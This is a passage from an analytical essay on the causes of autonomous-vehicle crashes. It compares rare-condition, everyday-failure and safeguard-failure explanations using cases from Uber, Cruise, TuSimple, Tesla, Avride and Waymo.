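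Koopman thinks machine learning is inherently overconfident on edge cases and that the problem is far from solved, though he offers no measurements. This overconfidence matters because a robotaxi can request advice from a remote human assistant only if its software detects that it needs help.

### Small errors that lead somewhere new

Many driving networks learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of a lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from there. Because the network's steering affects its next camera images, a small error can put the car in a position that is less common in the recordings, where the network's next error may be larger.

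For example, suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it recovers at once from each error, it makes an average of 0.06 wrong decisions in the first minute. If every decision after the first error is also wrong, the average is about 18.

Tests on recorded data cannot detect this problem. *TerrainFormer* describes a network for off-road vehicles that chose the right action in 87.31% of test frames. But the vehicle's motion came from the recording, so the network's choices never affected its next input. The researchers note that the figure measures frame-by-frame imitation, not driving competence.

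Weak evidence suggests that household robots are sensitive to starting position. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports 387 attempts at tasks that robots had learned by imitation. When users could move the robot's base, it picked up pasta in 10 of 17 attempts, compared with 16 of 16 when it docked at fixed landmarks under full automation. The researchers attribute the generally lower success to users accidentally moving the base. However, the robot picked up a mug more often when users could move the base (18 of 19 attempts) than under full automation (11 of 16).

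Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, try to bring a car back before such errors accumulate. They first estimate the states from which an existing driving network would stay safe indefinitely. They then look for states from which the network would eventually crash but different actions could still return the car to safety. A second network corrects the first only in those states. In simulations of 1,708 urban driving scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48%.

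They also prove that the car stays safe after any disturbance from which recovery is possible. The proof assumes that the car's next state is fully determined by its current state and action, and that the boundaries between the regions are known. In practice, neural networks estimate the boundaries, and their estimates may be poor in the states that the training data seldom covered.

### Dangers an agent has learned to avoid

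In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Zachary Lipton and colleagues showed in 2016 that, even on toy problems, such agents periodically return to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid. A typical agent of that period trained on a memory of its recent experience. Suppose the memory holds the last million steps and the agent has learned to stay away from a cliff. After a million steps without a fall, the memory contains no examples of falling, so the agent no longer gets any training on the danger of the cliff. Its estimates of the danger drift until it falls again and relearns to avoid the cliff.

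To prevent this, Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to predict imminent catastrophe and used its predictions to penalise the agent for approaching it. Developers who retrain a car's software offline can also avoid this kind of forgetting by keeping old crashes in the training set. But as Liu and Feng point out, a car has fewer new dangerous moments to learn from as it gets safer.

Retraining to fix one fault can also damage unrelated behaviour, because the same parameters serve many situations. Henry Liu calls this the "seesaw problem" in *Self-driving cars*, a July 2026 announcement from University of Michigan Engineering. Developers train the software on variations of one problem, and later another side of it or a completely new problem appears. For this reason, Guan and Li freeze the original network's parameters, and their corrections switch off when the car returns to a state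 it can handle.

### What early test records show about learned components

If these mechanisms are at work, learned components should be a major source of failures. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied the causes of failures in California's early test records, which covered 144 cars, 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2016. Their software classified each disengagement by matching keywords in the company's written explanation to categories of fault. They attributed 64% of disengagements to learned components, made up of about 44% from perception and 20% from planning and control.

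The 64% is probably based on fewer disengagements than the paper's total. The paper gives an informative breakdown for only four companies, Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, which together reported about 1,430 disengagements. Weighting their figures by the number of disengagements gives 64%. The figures ranged from 3% at Volkswagen to 88% at Delphi.

Even if the figure is right, it shows where failures arose, not whether the conditions were rare. Banerjee and colleagues counted missed traffic lights and lane markings as perception failures, along with sun glare and failures to detect construction zones or emergency vehicles. In one report, Nissan wrote only that the car did not see the vehicle ahead. A car that often failed at everyday perception would produce just as high a share as one that failed only in strange conditions.

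### Training on near misses

If the main obstacle is a shortage of dangerous examples, near misses are an obvious source of more. Liu, who co-wrote the curse-of-rarity paper, led a University of Michigan study that trained driving software on near misses as well as crashes. University of Michigan Engineering reports that near misses were a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. In Liu and Feng's terms, including them lowers *r* by 3. The simulation generates such situations and gives them priority in training, according to *Self-driving cars*, a summary by the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, which helped fund the study.

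Near misses also contain information that crashes lack, because they usually include a manoeuvre that worked, whereas a crash provides only an outcome to avoid. Keeping only crashes would also break the zero-average assumption in Liu and Feng's theorem, because the discarded near misses still contain information useful for training.

The researchers tested the result at Mcity, the university's test track, and reported a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance, although the announcement also gives the figure as "up to 90%" in one place. The announcement doesn't define safety performance, so the figure could refer to crashes per mile or to the share of staged scenarios that ended badly. The figure is encouraging for this training method, but it can't be converted into an accident rate on public roads.

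*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near misses can make crash-rate estimates more precise. With crashes alone, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, or 32% for ten crashes. Near misses can reduce this error if researchers know how often each type turns into a crash. The paper cites a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. That ratio is closer to ten than to the thousand in Michigan's simulations, so the amount of extra data depends a lot on the setting and on what counts as a near miss. The benefit also depends on near misses and crashes having the same causes, because many close calls with cars that cut in would do little to help a network recognise an overturned lorry.

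### Models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that a network that generalises well enough may not need to have seen a condition to handle it. Liu and Feng accept better generalisation as one possible solution and note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours. A person starts those lessons with years of experience of how people and objects behave. Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, might give a car some of that background, though Liu and Feng warn that such models can hallucinate.

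If this worked completely, rare conditions would no longer have higher accident rates merely because they were rare. A condition that made up 2% of a fleet's miles would account for about 2% of its accidents, unless it was dangerous for some other reason, as ice is. Partial success would bring the two percentages closer together.

Two recent simulation studies used vision-language models to guide reinforcement learning and tested the resulting driving systems in heavier traffic. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) tested its system on a four-lane road with more vehicles than it had met in training. With 50 vehicles on the road, its driving score was 70% higher than a comparison method's, and with 150 it was 113% higher. Both methods did worse as traffic increased, so the percentage gap may have widened partly because the comparison method's score was smaller.

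*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also reports a safety advantage that grows with traffic density. The success rate of one rival, ChatScene-PPO, fell from 90% on empty roads to 20% in dense traffic. On empty roads, DriveVLM-RL had no collisions but succeeded in only 70% of runs.

Both results suggest that general knowledge can slow the decline in performance when conditions change. But heavy traffic is common and involves familiar vehicles, so handling more of them does not show that a driving system can tell a worker holding a stop sign from a pedestrian leaning on one.

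## The ordinary-traffic view: machines still fail at common tasks

The rare-state view holds only if developers have already fixed the common failures. Critics of the industry say developers haven't, and that companies call a situation an "edge case" because their cars handle it badly, regardless of how often drivers encounter it.

Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July that such cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency" and added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

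Emergency scenes are rare as a share of driving time. Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026) reports that, in the months before the letter, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Few drivers ever come near a mass shooting, but all learn to let ambulances through. Morrison's point is stronger as a claim about what developers should have foreseen than as one about frequency, and developers with large fleets have little excuse for surprise. If each of 3,000 robotaxis came across an emergency scene once a month, the fleet would deal with about 100 a day.

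Journalists have made similar criticisms. Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps don't count as edge cases because the situations, such as those involving school buses, are relatively common. Transport Topics describes cars struggling with situations that human drivers commonly encounter. The chip company Ambarella goes further in its blog post *The edge cases were never edge cases*, claiming that the industry has for years used the term for any situation a deployed system fails to handle. Ambarella has an interest in this claim because it sells processors as a remedy. But if the industry does use the term that way, "accidents happen in edge cases" is true by definition, however common the conditions were.

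Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, has long criticised how companies test these systems. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she blames failures on the systems' "fundamental lack of contextual reasoning" and on poor understanding of what counts as maturity in such technology. The first cause fits the rare-state view quite well, since a car that can't reason about context will do worst in unfamiliar situations. The second is a criticism of companies that put unfinished systems on public roads.

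In a later talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) grouped Californian crashes from 2022 and 2023 under four headings: perception, planning, struck from behind, and unexpected actions by others. All four are everyday parts of driving, but the headings don't show how common the conditions were, since a perception failure might involve a parked car in sunshine or an overturned lorry in fog.

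### Avride: 16 crashes with an operator aboard

The best example for the ordinary-traffic view is Avride, which runs self-driving Hyundai Ioniq 5s in Austin and Dallas. It has carried Uber passengers in Dallas since December 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists a fleet of about 200 vehicles. In every crash, the software was driving and an operator was supervising from the driver's seat.

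Investigators watched a video of each crash. They saw cars change lanes into vehicles alongside, fail to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, fail to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and strike stationary objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA's review was preliminary, and it concluded only that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" at these tasks.

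Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one of the reports NHTSA cites, which describes a crash in Austin on a clear January evening. A pickup truck trying to turn left stopped at a junction, and the Avride car behind ran into the back of it at 3 mph. Avride recorded the car as within its operational design domain. Nothing in the report suggests an unusual condition, and stopping behind a turning vehicle is a basic task that people learn in their first few driving lessons.

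*Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, Jones's report for the Texas broadcaster KERA, describes other crashes. In Dallas in December 2025, a robotaxi hit the door of a parked truck, and someone suffered a minor injury. Another robotaxi in Dallas merged into a van while avoiding a truck. One crash involved a Dumpster. In some cases, other drivers turned into the robotaxis. Only one crash report mentioned an operator trying to intervene.

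In The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*, Avride replied that most of its vehicles had been travelling slowly, that other road users' actions had led to many of the events, and that incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage. It also said it had made changes in response to every incident between December and March.

Other drivers' mistakes don't rule out a software failure, since braking for someone who cuts in is part of driving. The claim about mileage would be a good answer if Avride had published the mileage. Even then, 16 crashes would be a small sample. Suppose eight happened in the first half of the period and eight in the second, when the fleet drove twice as far. The crash rate would have halved, but a fall at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the underlying rate had not changed.

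The severity figures are also in doubt. NHTSA has opened an "audit query" into Avride's reporting because the company reported no injuries in crashes where local police recorded injuries, according to CarComplaints.com's *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries*.

In August 2026 Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the system could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane without yielding or leaving enough room, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to prevent a collision. Avride attributes this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". It is unclear from this explanation whether the scenarios were rare.

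In three updates between January and March, Avride restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. The last update had reached the whole fleet by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. If the repair works, Avride removed a common type of failure within about five months of its first passenger rides. However, the recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, not the crashes in which cars ran into stopped vehicles or stationary objects.

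### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla's record is more mixed. The company launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. At first it redacted the narrative in every crash report, so Insurance Journal (2026) could give few details about two crashes beyond the fact that robotaxis had backed into objects in parking lots.

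Tesla later refiled its crash reports with the narratives included, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces those narratives. The crashes occurred from July 2025 to March 2026, and every car had a safety monitor aboard.

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping | 7 | 0–2 mph |
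| A car reversed into the moving Tesla | 1 | 6 mph |
| The software drove into a stationary object or vehicle | 5 | 1–18 mph |
| A remote driver steered into a fixed object | 2 | 8–9 mph |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 27 mph |
| A tyre punctured and then touched a kerb | 1 | 17 mph |

Other road users struck the Tesla in almost half of these crashes. The software may still have contributed to some of them, because a car that moves unpredictably is more likely to be hit. In one case, the Tesla stopped at a yield sign and then crept forward at 2 mph, and an SUV hit it from behind.

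The five crashes into stationary things support the ordinary-traffic view better. The cars hit a chain at a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, a wooden pole, a kerb beside an empty parking space and the bed of a parked tow truck. Electrek calls such obstacles edge cases. That label is reasonable for the trailer hitch but not for the kerb, since nearly every street in Austin has one.

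The latest federal file, which covers crashes up to September 2026, brings the total to 43. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 19 crashes with a monitor aboard and 24 without. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a crash at about 29 mph in Dallas, where a robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone. One of its two riders later said they had sought medical care.

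Remote drivers were in control in five of the 43 crashes, although Tesla reported its automation as engaged in all five. In four of them, Motorhead notes, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes one of these cars, which had stopped on a residential street in Dallas between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. A remote driver took over and touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. The collision was the remote driver's error, but the driver had taken over because the software could not get through a narrow gap. A car that gets stuck without crashing produces no crash report, so the crash data omit most failures of this kind.

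The federal file for driver assistance still has redactions. It includes four crashes from September 2026 in which test drivers were supervising Tesla's Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi. Tesla withheld all four narratives, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. One of the four happened at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, whereas none of the 43 robotaxi crashes took place on a highway. The narratives available to the public therefore describe Tesla's mistakes in slow traffic and leave out the high-speed crash.

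### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school, according to CarPro's *NHTSA to driverless cars get out of the way*. Waymo said the car detected her and braked from roughly 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

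Many people would call this an ordinary hazard. Parents double-park outside schools, children run, and driving instructors teach learners to expect a child behind a parked vehicle. On this view, the software's important decision was how fast to drive before the girl appeared.

A rough calculation shows how much that choice could matter. For a given braking rate and distance, the difference between the squares of a car's initial and final speeds is fixed. Here it is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car braking equally hard from √253, or just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching her.

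The event was also statistically rare. A car may pass thousands of parked vehicles for every child who runs out too late for it to stop. Koopman counts new combinations of ordinary things as edge cases, and this scene combined a school, a double-parked SUV and a running child hidden by the SUV until the last moment. Training data probably contains many examples of each but far fewer of all three together.

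Both descriptions are accurate, and neither shows that the software performed badly. According to Electrek, Waymo claims a human driver would probably have reacted more slowly and hit the girl at twice the speed. That comparison comes from Waymo's own model and is about reactions, but a careful human might have been driving more slowly to begin with. NHTSA and the NTSB were still investigating in November 2026.

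### Early failures and lasting ones

Defenders of the rare-state view can reasonably answer that the Avride and Tesla crashes happened in young services. A new programme whose cars kept bumping into pickups would be at the start of test-and-fix, like the hypothetical car with common and rare faults. Its crashes would show how mature the programme was, not which failures remain after repair.

Avride's recall fits this explanation, since the company reports a frequent failure followed by a quick repair. But "young" is an imprecise description of these systems. Avride has been developing its system since 2017, according to The Autopian, and Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of the driver-assistance software that its customers already use. Both companies still had trouble with basic manoeuvres when they began carrying passengers.

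Tesla's crash rate doesn't yet show whether the common failures are disappearing. Fortune (2026) estimated about one crash per 57,000 miles up to mid-January 2026. Motorhead puts driverless travel up to September at nearly 2 million miles, which works out at a lower rate of about one crash per 83,000 miles. However, driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead argues that they grew faster than mileage. By then Tesla had expanded beyond Austin and introduced the Cybercab, and new conditions can temporarily bring back early failures, as Bishop and Bloomfield saw with telephone switches. The mileage is also uncertain, because Tesla claims 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October.

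People could use the maturity explanation to excuse any ordinary failure unless they specify when a programme counts as mature. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound gives a rough limit. After T miles of testing and successfully fixing faults, any fault that causes failures much more often than once in T miles should be gone. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles and its cars still hit stopped vehicles once every 2 million miles. Its engineers have had about 50 such crashes to learn from. If the same fault caused them all, the repairs are not working and the ordinary-traffic view is right about that fleet.

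The rare-state view could still be right if the 50 crashes had 50 different causes, even though each would be recorded as a collision with a stopped vehicle. A car that stops behind other vehicles twice a mile and hits one every 2 million miles fails once in 4 million attempts. Something must have been different about that attempt, perhaps an odd reflection or just a small random error in estimating distance.

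Engineers could investigate a failure by replaying the recorded scene in simulation with small changes to speeds, positions and lighting. A car that fails in most versions has a problem with the task itself. If it fails only in a narrow range of conditions, the trigger was probably unusual. Companies have the recordings to do this and could publish the results without releasing the recordings.

Outsiders would also need failure rates per encounter, such as collisions per million stops behind another vehicle, from one city over several years. The rare-state view predicts that these rates will fall steeply for common tasks and that the remaining crashes will have many different causes. If the ordinary-traffic view is right, the rates will level off and the same failures will recur. The rates should come from driving without a supervisor, or include the times a supervisor took over, because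 an alert supervisor can prevent crashes without the software improving.

Waymo has the most mature American fleet, and its recent failures include both rare and common situations. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, describes two recalls the company filed in November 2026. One followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, which is a rare combination. The other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Roadworks are common on freeways, and California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, although Waymo attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances". NHTSA was also asking whether an earlier software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

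A standard test of common manoeuvres would make it easier to compare young and mature fleets. In 2021, Cummings called for companies and regulators to agree on clear criteria and certification before such systems reach the public, and wrote that demonstrations "should not be a substitute for testing". NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun work on national competency standards for automated driving.

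## The system view: a rare condition starts the accident and weak safeguards complete it

The rare-state and ordinary-traffic views differ on which situations cause the software to make errors. On the system view, the more important question is why an error went on to hurt someone. Some errors are certain to happen, so people who hold this view examine all the safeguards that should have caught them, such as backup braking, a human supervisor, limits on when the machine may move, and the company's own checks.

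The sociologist Charles Perrow set out a version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Operators assumed the valve was shut, misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that accidents like this should be expected in systems where parts interact in ways nobody planned and trouble spreads faster than people can step in. He also warned that extra safety devices can create new interactions.

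Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when nothing enforces a necessary constraint, such as "the car must not move while a person is underneath it". This can happen even when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software, working as written, shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because engineers can look for such constraints in advance and build in ways to enforce them.

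A simple formula shows how triggers and safeguards combine:

accident rate = rate of the trigger × chance that every safeguard then fails

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once per million miles and two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, there is one accident per 10 billion miles. If the second safeguard fails half the time when the first has failed, perhaps because both rely on the same camera, there is one accident per 200 million miles. Accidents are 50 times as common in the second case, though the dangerous situation is equally rare in both. Identifying a rare situation that starts accidents therefore explains little about the accident rate unless we also know how the safeguards fail.

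### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event | Part in the accident |
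|---|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone | Safeguard fails |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle | Trigger |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label switches repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle | Trigger |
| 1.5 | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Trigger |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Safeguard fails |
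| 1 | The operator looks up | Too late to avoid the crash |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Safeguard fails |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph | Harm |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. Without a history, it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The software also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it tracked her for more than four seconds before it recognised that she was in the car's path.

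This trigger was unusual at any given moment but easy to foresee. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operators' training covered jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they occasionally saw people crossing mid-block.

Two design rules together prevented emergency braking. Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. The software was also allowed to brake hard only to prevent a collision, not to reduce its severity. The car was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, stopping from its speed at the time takes about 68 feet at 0.92 g and about 87 feet at 0.71 g. The software therefore treated the crash as unavoidable and did not brake hard. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared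 that false alarms would trigger hard braking.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber switched the braking off because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank conflicting commands. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction between safety devices, but Uber later fixed it by changing its radar frequency so that both systems could run.

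The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, and supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car video. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

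### Why supervisors miss what they can see

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the weakness of relying on a person to supervise automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore spends long periods watching a machine that works, which people do badly, and has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. The operator also gradually loses that skill through lack of practice.

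Bainbridge's account only partly fits the Tempe crash. The operator streamed the show for the whole trip, so her attention did not drift gradually during a dull shift. The NTSB nevertheless calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. It cites research that found people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

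Test-and-fix can therefore weaken human supervision. Suppose repairs cut a car's dangerous errors by a factor of ten, but the supervisor, now bored, catches only 50% of them instead of 90%. The number of errors that get past the supervisor then falls by only half.

The largest body of American evidence on this problem comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In 2022, NHTSA analysed sixteen crashes involving emergency vehicles or road-maintenance trucks. In the crashes captured on video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

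The agency had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or reduce the damage. In 59 of the crashes that investigators examined closely, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. A car at 65 mph covers almost 480 feet in five seconds, which is enough distance for an alert driver to stop on a dry road.

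The drivers in those 59 crashes had time to respond, whatever caused the software's error. Their supervision failed even though they had been told to pay attention. But these figures don't measure how often drivers catch Autopilot's errors, because the investigation started from crashes, and there is usually no crash report when a driver brakes in time.

A recall also followed a series of crashes with emergency vehicles. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the recall addressed a common theme in the crashes rather than one reproducible fault. The system neither kept itself within its operational design domain nor did enough to make drivers watch the road. A manufacturer can improve both safeguards without knowing which obstacle the software will miss next.

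### TuSimple, April 2022

The trigger TuSimple reported for its accident was inside the truck, rather than on the road as in the Tempe and Autopilot crashes. On 6 April 2022, a truck fitted with the company's self-driving system was on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer aboard. According to the company's report to NHTSA, which Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes, the truck was within its operational design domain, and the driver and engineer tried to engage the system before its computer had initialised.

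According to an internal company document described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the system still held a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been erased. Once engaged, the system carried out the command, and the truck veered across the highway and hit a concrete barrier while the safety driver tried to steer back. Nobody was hurt, and TuSimple reported a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit.

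The trigger was an unusual combination of a partly started computer and an old command. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so the command belonged to a different stretch of road. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Koopman, told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash:

- The system should refuse to engage unless it is working properly.
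- It should reject commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old.
- It should never turn the wheels that sharply at 65 mph.

Any one of these would have been enough, and none requires the software to recognise anything on the road. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a learned component contributed either. The crash therefore supports a broad version of the rare-state view, in which unusual internal conditions cause accidents, but it is not evidence about whether neural networks fail on unfamiliar scenes.

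TuSimple first blamed the crash on human error. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, and that the federal truck-safety agency closed its investigation without a penalty. TuSimple also changed the system so that nobody could engage it unless it was fully functional, a change that a former TuSimple engineer told the Journal was long overdue. Other people familiar with the matter said safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed the complaints. TuSimple said it actively reviews concerns employees raise.

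### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from a legal and a technical report that Cruise commissioned.

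| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Part in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman walks across the Cruise car's lane against the signal, and the car speeds up because its software predicts she will be clear in time | Missed precaution |
| −4.8 | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan suggest a collision, but the software does not consider one | Missed precaution |
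| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Trigger |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, and the car does not yet brake | Safeguard fails |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software identifies a side impact | Harm; safeguard fails |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Safeguard works briefly |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her | Safeguard causes harm |
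| 5.8 | Her legs make a wheel slip, and the software begins to slow the car | Partial safeguard |
| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet | End of movement |

If the car had braked at −0.78 seconds, it would have missed her, even with the delay in the brakes. The second injury came from a safety feature. After a problem, Cruise's cars were designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash, and here the software made the car pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a technical report by the consultancy Exponent found three errors behind that decision: the software failed to determine where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and exactly where the car was.

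Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense. This is the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which the parts work roughly as designed but nothing enforces the necessary safety constraint. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Instead, it moved about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and found the car already pulling over.

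Cruise employees used phrases like "insane hypothetical" to describe the difficulty of tracking a pedestrian in such a crash. A car that has just hit someone should find out where that person is before it moves, however the person got there, as Koopman and Widen also argue. The Nissan's part in the crash was rare, but an engineer could have written that rule without foreseeing it.

The company's conduct afterwards affected what regulators could learn, though it didn't injure anyone. The legal report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met with regulators and other officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

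### Austin, January 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
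2. Three other vehicles passed the bus on its own side of the road.
3. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry, so the usual signs of a rare condition were missing. Waymo had announced a recall a month earlier, after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

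The first safeguards worked, because the car stopped and its software requested help. Then the assistant, whose job was to correct the software's mistakes, made a mistake by answering "No". The NTSB has not yet determined why, so it would be premature to blame a poor camera view, time pressure or carelessness. It is also unclear from the account why the software accepted an answer that conflicted with the lights and stop arms. If the software had already detected them with high confidence, a rule against overriding that detection would have prevented the violation. If it hadn't, the trigger was a perception problem with an everyday object, as expected on the ordinary-traffic view.

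### What remote assistance needs

A remote assistant has a version of Bainbridge's problem. The person isn't watching a single car all day, but gets the cases the software could not handle, often without having seen what led up to them. In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman gives four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

- The car has to recognise when it needs help. The Cruise car did not, and began to pull over before anyone had looked at the scene.
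- The assistant needs to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing the moments before the request. A live picture may not reveal whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit by the car.
- There has to be enough time, and enough control over the vehicle, to solve the problem. Koopman thinks that understanding a complicated scene could take tens of seconds.
- The company needs to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often cannot detect them. He gives the example of an assistant who misjudges the colour of a traffic light.

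The Austin incident met the first condition and failed the second or fourth, depending on what the assistant could see. The third condition can fail across a whole fleet if many cars ask for help at once.

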